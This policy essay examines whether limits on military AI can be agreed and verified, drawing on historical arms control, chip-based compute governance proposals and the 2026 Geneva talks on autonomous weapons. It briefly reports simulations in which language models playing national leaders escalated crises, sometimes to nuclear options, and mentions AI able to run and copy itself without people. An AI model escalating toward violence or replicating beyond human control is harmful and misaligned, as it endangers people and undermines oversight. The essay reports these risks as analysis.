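| Gas in Europe, 1914–18 | Possibly decisive | Yes, within months | No | Yes | Broke |
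| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Modest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Gas against weaker opponents | High | No | Yes | Usually | Broke repeatedly |
| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | High to Soviet planners | With nuclear weapons | Partly | Rarely | Broke in secret |
| Battleships, 1922–36 | Decisive | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Held, then Japan left |
| Blinding lasers since 1995 | Low | Yes | Yes | If used | Held |
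| Landmines on Russia's borders | Low, then high | Russia never gave them up | Yes | Partly | Five states left |
| Nuclear forces under New START | Decisive | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 2020 | Held, then expired |

A clear rule seems to help but isn't enough, since Syria and Finland both knew what the rule was. Of the factors in the table, the ability to retaliate in kind best distinguishes the two uses of gas after 1925. Eight cases are too few to settle the matter, though, and whoever fills in such a table already knows how each case ended. It is especially easy to label a weapon "low value" in hindsight. European generals would have called gas promising in 1914 and disappointing in 1918, even though it had become more lethal in between.

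### Decisive weapons

Rival great powers have never sustained a complete ban on a weapon they all thought decisive. The ban on poison gas broke in 1915, when gas came closest to being decisive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from building nuclear weapons but lets five keep theirs.

Limits have a better record. The naval treaties restricted battleships for 14 years. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, restricted missile defences for 30 years and kept some limit on long-range nuclear forces for most of the time between 1972 and 2026. Each party still had enough weapons to defend itself, so a rival who cheated a little could not gain much. A hundred hidden warheads would barely have mattered when each side had 1,550, but they would have mattered enormously if both had promised to have none. A complete ban on a decisive weapon therefore needs much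 better verification than a limit does.

It also helped that few countries had to agree. Scharre and Lamberth note that Cold War treaties had complicated rules but essentially two parties, and that several collapsed when other states became important. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 because of North Korea and Iran, and Russia had complained that the 1987 missile treaty did not bind China.

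The premise that states can't verify or enforce an agreement is therefore too strong as a general rule. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, could count each other's missiles. But the premise does hold for biological weapons, and enforcement has been weak almost everywhere because no authority can punish a great power. States complied mostly because they expected their rivals to stop complying if they did.

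### When a threat returns

Limits on weapons can end quickly when they depend on a country feeling safe. In 1523 Henry VIII of England barred anyone with an income under £100 a year from owning a gun. Twenty years later, at war with France, he allowed every male aged 16 or over to have one. Scharre and Lamberth suspected in 2022 that the landmine ban had the same weakness. They wrote that after the Cold War many countries might have felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway. Finland and Ukraine had talked of leaving the ban as early as 2014.

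The withdrawals support the claim that a single holdout can undo restraint, but only locally. Russia never joined, and the members that left are the ones that fear a Russian invasion, while others, such as Portugal and Japan, have stayed. If a treaty banned a weapon that could reach any country, such as a long-range missile, no member would be far enough from a holdout to be safe.

The five states also left openly, giving the six months' notice the treaty requires. Japan had given two years' notice in 1934. Their rivals therefore had plenty of time to react, which they would not have had if these governments had broken the ban in secret, as the Soviet Union did. Finland also could not deploy mines immediately, because it had destroyed its stock and has to restart production at home (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*). Although a landmine is one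 of the simplest weapons an army can buy, the current schedule has the first new ones appearing about two years after Finland left the treaty.

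## Whether limits on military AI can be agreed and checked

From the 1960s, satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile sites without asking permission. Most weapons are harder to count from orbit, so to check a rival's promise, a state has to ask for access to the rival's bases and factories. Whether states can limit military AI depends partly on how much access inspectors would need and what else they would see.

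### What inspection gives away

Arms control is surprisingly rare given what arming costs. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, or 2.2 percent of its output. Two rivals that agreed to spend less could keep the same balance between them and save the money. Coe and Vaynman argue that the usual explanation, fear that the other side will cheat in secret, does not fully explain why rivals fail to agree, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let its rival inspect it.

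Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Inspection must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions.

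A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, illustrates what "thorough enough" means. Suppose a secret programme costs a state 1 a year and has a 10 percent chance of succeeding each year. Success would leave the state 40 better off than if the agreement had collapsed without it, so a year of cheating has an expected gain of 3 before counting the risk of losing the agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 10 more than losing it, and the state loses it if the programme succeeds or is discovered. To deter cheating, inspectors then need at least a 22 percent chance each year of finding an unfinished programme.

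If the programme has a 30 percent chance of succeeding each year, the expected gain from cheating rises to 11. Even inspectors who always found the programme at the end of the year could not deter cheating, because the programme would too often have succeeded by then. Limits on a fast-moving technology such as AI therefore need more frequent checks than limits on battleships did, which usually means giving inspectors more access.

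Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in rivalries that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The remaining doubts about its weapons contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to ensure that Germany stayed weaker, but Britain resisted them because they would have exposed weaknesses in its own forces. The naval treaties avoided this problem because spies could track battleship construction.

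### Telling a weapon from a civilian product

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two variables. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. This depends on what the two look like, whether they come from the same production lines, where armed forces put them, and how fast a state can convert one into the other. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions are hard to tell apart, and a closer look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

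Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles. The Americans asked for extensive inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, and the space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

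Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies this way. Only two ever had the easiest combination: long-range rockets after 1970 and satellites before 1970. States agreed to limits on both. Five had the hardest combination, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone": cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970. The only agreement in that group is the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union broke in secret. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join the group and predict that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges".

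This prediction goes beyond their data. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, and that rule would have excluded AI in general. AI is also too broad to rate as a whole, so the table has separate ratings for three things a limit could cover. These ratings are rough judgements.

| What states would limit | How easily outsiders could spot a breach | What else inspectors might see |
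|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Hardly at all for small drones | Designs and weak points of other drones |
| Targeting software | Hardly at all | Intelligence sources and target lists |
| Training of the most capable models | Fairly easily, while it needs very large data centres | Trade secrets and possibly the models themselves |

### Software in a drone

Small drones are hard to limit even without AI, because many military models look like the ones that farmers and film crews buy. A ban on autonomous weapons adds a problem that the two variables don't cover. Inspectors would have to distinguish a drone whose pilot chooses the target from one whose software does, and the two may be physically identical. A single software update can turn the first into the second, so even an inspector who had read all the code could not vouch for the drone a day later.

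A drone's behavior in battle gives only hints about whether it chose its own target. A drone that keeps attacking after a jammer has cut its radio link may have picked the target itself, or it may be following a vehicle that a pilot marked a few seconds earlier. Larger systems, such as uncrewed fighter aircraft, are easier to count, but counting them doesn't show whether a person or software chooses their targets.

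Targeting software is even harder to check. It runs on ordinary servers, and some of it is the same software that offices use, as the Pentagon's use of Claude for intelligence analysis showed. To find out how an army used such a system, an inspector would need to see the surveillance and spies' reports that went into it and the targets that came out. These are among the records most armies would least want a rival to read.

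For technologies like these, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of possession. States could agree, for example, that no weapon may attack a person unless a human has approved the attack, while leaving armies free to own any drones they want. The Geneva Protocol took this approach to gas. Outsiders could then investigate a suspicious attack without inspecting drone factories. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states could respond only after the damage is done. A gas attack also leaves recognisable injuries, but a bomb from an autonomous drone leaves the same crater as any other bomb, so proof that no human approved the attack would have to come from the attacker's own records.

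### Data centres and chips

The outlook is better for limits on training the most capable models. Katzke and Futerman apply the same two variables and agree that states are unlikely to control AI in general. They make an exception for a project to build superintelligence, because its data centres would be hard to hide and little else would depend on the project until it succeeded. They suggest keeping such training separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets.

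They are right about the buildings, but it is less clear that outsiders could tell one training run from another. Companies train commercial models in the same kind of data centre with the same chips, and a run meant to produce superintelligence might look like one meant to produce a better office assistant. States could avoid this problem by limiting the size of every training run, whatever its purpose. That rule would be easier to check but would also hold back commercial products.

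Nuclear inspectors could often settle a dispute with a physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which the 1987 missile treaty banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can do the same for an AI model, and methods for working out what happens inside one are not yet good enough to convince every expert. Inspectors can still count AI chips, because those are physical objects.

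Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes how an agreement based on chips might work:

1. Governments set a ceiling on the computing that anyone may use in one training run.
2. They move every large cluster of AI chips into data centres that they monitor.
3. They track new chips from the factory, so that none go anywhere else.
4. Equipment in the data centres detects runs above the ceiling, and foreign inspectors check the equipment.
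5. Governments also restrict research into ways of training with less computing, which would make the ceiling useless.

People could keep using existing models. The third step looks the most practical, because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and depend on a few suppliers for their machines and memory. Finding chips already sold is harder, especially smuggled ones, but most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres.

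The fourth step is the weakest. The equipment has to distinguish training a model from running one without revealing much else, even when a government is trying to cheat. So far engineers have produced only prototypes and demonstrations. If governments didn't trust the equipment, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that no power was reaching them. That would be convincing, but the chips could no longer be used commercially.

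Coe and Vaynman's problem applies in full to military data centres. Each side would want to know that the other had no large hidden cluster, but neither would want to open its secret sites to inspection. Each could partly check the other from outside, using satellite images, electricity use and sales records.

A state may also have reasons to want inspectors. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspections to steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the officials also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, by letting it confirm that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb. A government that feared a strike on its data centres could want inspections for the same reason.

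### Human control of nuclear launch

The clearest American and Chinese commitment on military AI concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. This was a policy statement with no legal force and no means of checking compliance. Xi, Trump and Putin could take the idea further in the dialogue on nuclear risks that they promised in Shenzhen.

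Governments could only partly check a promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches. They could describe their launch procedures to each other, or let foreign officers watch a drill in which a crew has to act before a missile can fly. They would not open their real command systems to inspection, since a rival that learned how launch orders travel might learn how to block them. Such systems can also stay hidden from the public for years. In the 1980s the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, which was meant to get launch orders through even if an attack had killed the country's leaders, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. By most accounts, Perimeter still relied on officers in a bunker.

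The promise may hold anyway, because a government gains little by letting a machine start a nuclear war. The greater danger comes earlier, when AI sorts the information that commanders receive. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American plan to connect nuclear command to a wider network that works this way. A president could act on a mistaken summary from such a system and still formally be the human in control. Fujimoto and Benz also cite experiments in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options.

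### How governments could lose the option

Barnett mainly argues that governments could restrain advanced AI today but may be unable to later. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and judges five almost impossible to reverse. Two of the five, steady improvement in training methods and the arrival of entirely new ones, would make capable models cheaper to build. The other three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can run and copy itself without people.

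Much of Barnett's argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training one of the most capable models may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many chips, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore thinks agreements need to stop such a model from being trained at all.

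Better training methods would weaken a ceiling on computing even if nobody cheated. They reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, depending on the estimate. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 of the same chips in four years at the lower rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the higher rate. That range is too wide to say how long a ceiling would last before inspectors had to look for clusters small enough to fit in a garage. Progress would probably slow if the largest companies stopped experimenting, so Barnett wants limits on research as well, though he concedes that those would be hard to verify, above all in secret state laboratories.

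His recommendations are much more modest than a halt. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing instead of buying chips, and restrict the spread of chip-making machines. These steps would be useful under many kinds of agreement, including one that only slowed development. But they would also keep the technology in the hands of a few companies and the states where those companies operate, a drawback he doesn't dwell on. Other countries might see the plan as a way to exclude them.

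Barnett acknowledges that he can't say when the option will disappear, because no one knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. He takes this uncertainty as a reason to act early, but it also makes his claim hard to test. A government could hear the same warning every year and never learn whether it was too soon or too late. The direction of change is clearer, since chips are spreading and training methods are improving, and neither trend is likely to reverse by itself. Some of the political obstacles could be reversed. Barnett includes states' refusal to accept inspections among these, and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear sites to each other despite deep distrust.

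### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that now has 128 members. Its separate protocols cover particular weapons, and include the ban on blinding lasers and the early rules on landmines. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement.

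The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for a Review Conference, which they hold every five years or so. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots announced its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, described the same 98 states more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

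Russia and the United States led the opposition. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Israel had also signalled reluctance to accept binding rules. Jurist reported that Russia considers the existing laws of war sufficient. Most governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

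*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his view of each side's motives needs some caution. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key phrases were in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

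On Friday night the majority gave ground. It first replaced the protocol with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions that would probably become a protocol, then dropped the reference to a protocol. At about two in the morning the draft still told members to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of that wording, and its chief delegate is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

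The conference adopted that version on 21 November. A group of government experts will draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and members will then decide whether it should be binding.

People who were there disagreed about what they had achieved. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" (Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026)). Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that the effort had collapsed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the glass could be half full or half empty (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The experts now have a text to write rather than only a subject to discuss, but a government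 that rejected the word "negotiate" in 2026 can also reject that text in 2028.

### The summits on responsible military AI

Countries have sought much more modest commitments at a series of summits outside the UN, but these summits are also losing the support of the major powers. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to use military AI responsibly. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed.

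None of these documents binds anyone or provides for inspections. The United States also issued a voluntary declaration in 2023, and more than 50 countries endorsed it. An early version called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the version other countries endorsed that November left this out.

Documents like these can still be useful. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time is right for formal limits and recommend confidence-building measures. These are steps, such as sharing information about tests, that lower the risk of a misunderstanding without restricting what anyone builds. They are easier to accept than limits because each government decides how much to reveal, but for the same reason they prove little to a suspicious rival.

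### A treaty made elsewhere

One explanation for the result in Geneva is that the countries with the most advanced military AI won't bind themselves. Campaigners tend to blame the consensus rule, which let a few governments override most of the others. Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as governments did with landmines in 1997.

The consensus rule decided the outcome that night, since a vote would almost certainly have produced a mandate to negotiate. But the same rule didn't prevent the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, when the major powers had little use for the weapon. Autonomous weapons are different because Russia and the United States both want to be free to develop them. The shrinking list of signatures at the summits also suggests that the consensus rule isn't the whole explanation, since no country had a veto there and the declarations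 weren't binding. Bad relations between the major powers probably aren't the whole explanation either, since an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

Supporters could start again in the General Assembly or at a conference of their own, where no government would have a veto. The result might resemble the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, which 122 states voted to adopt but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for that treaty, founded the group that Løvold works for.

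A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States and Russia could have more effect than the nuclear ban has had, because many more countries could build or buy autonomous weapons than nuclear ones. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some are easy for criminal groups as well as states to buy or even make. Treaty members could refuse to produce or export the weapons or to supply parts for them. If Richard Price is right about gas, an early ban could also attach a stigma to the weapons that later affected countries outside the treaty. There may still be time for an early ban. Activists say that drones that can attack independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but ABC News reported that no army has yet deployed them widely.

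Such a treaty would not reassure a country that faces an army the treaty doesn't bind. The landmine withdrawals suggest that members bordering Russia would be the first to leave, if they joined at all. Better inspection would not have changed the outcome in Geneva either. The objections that Jurist and NPR describe were to having binding rules at all, and nobody had yet proposed inspections that Russia or the United States could have rejected.
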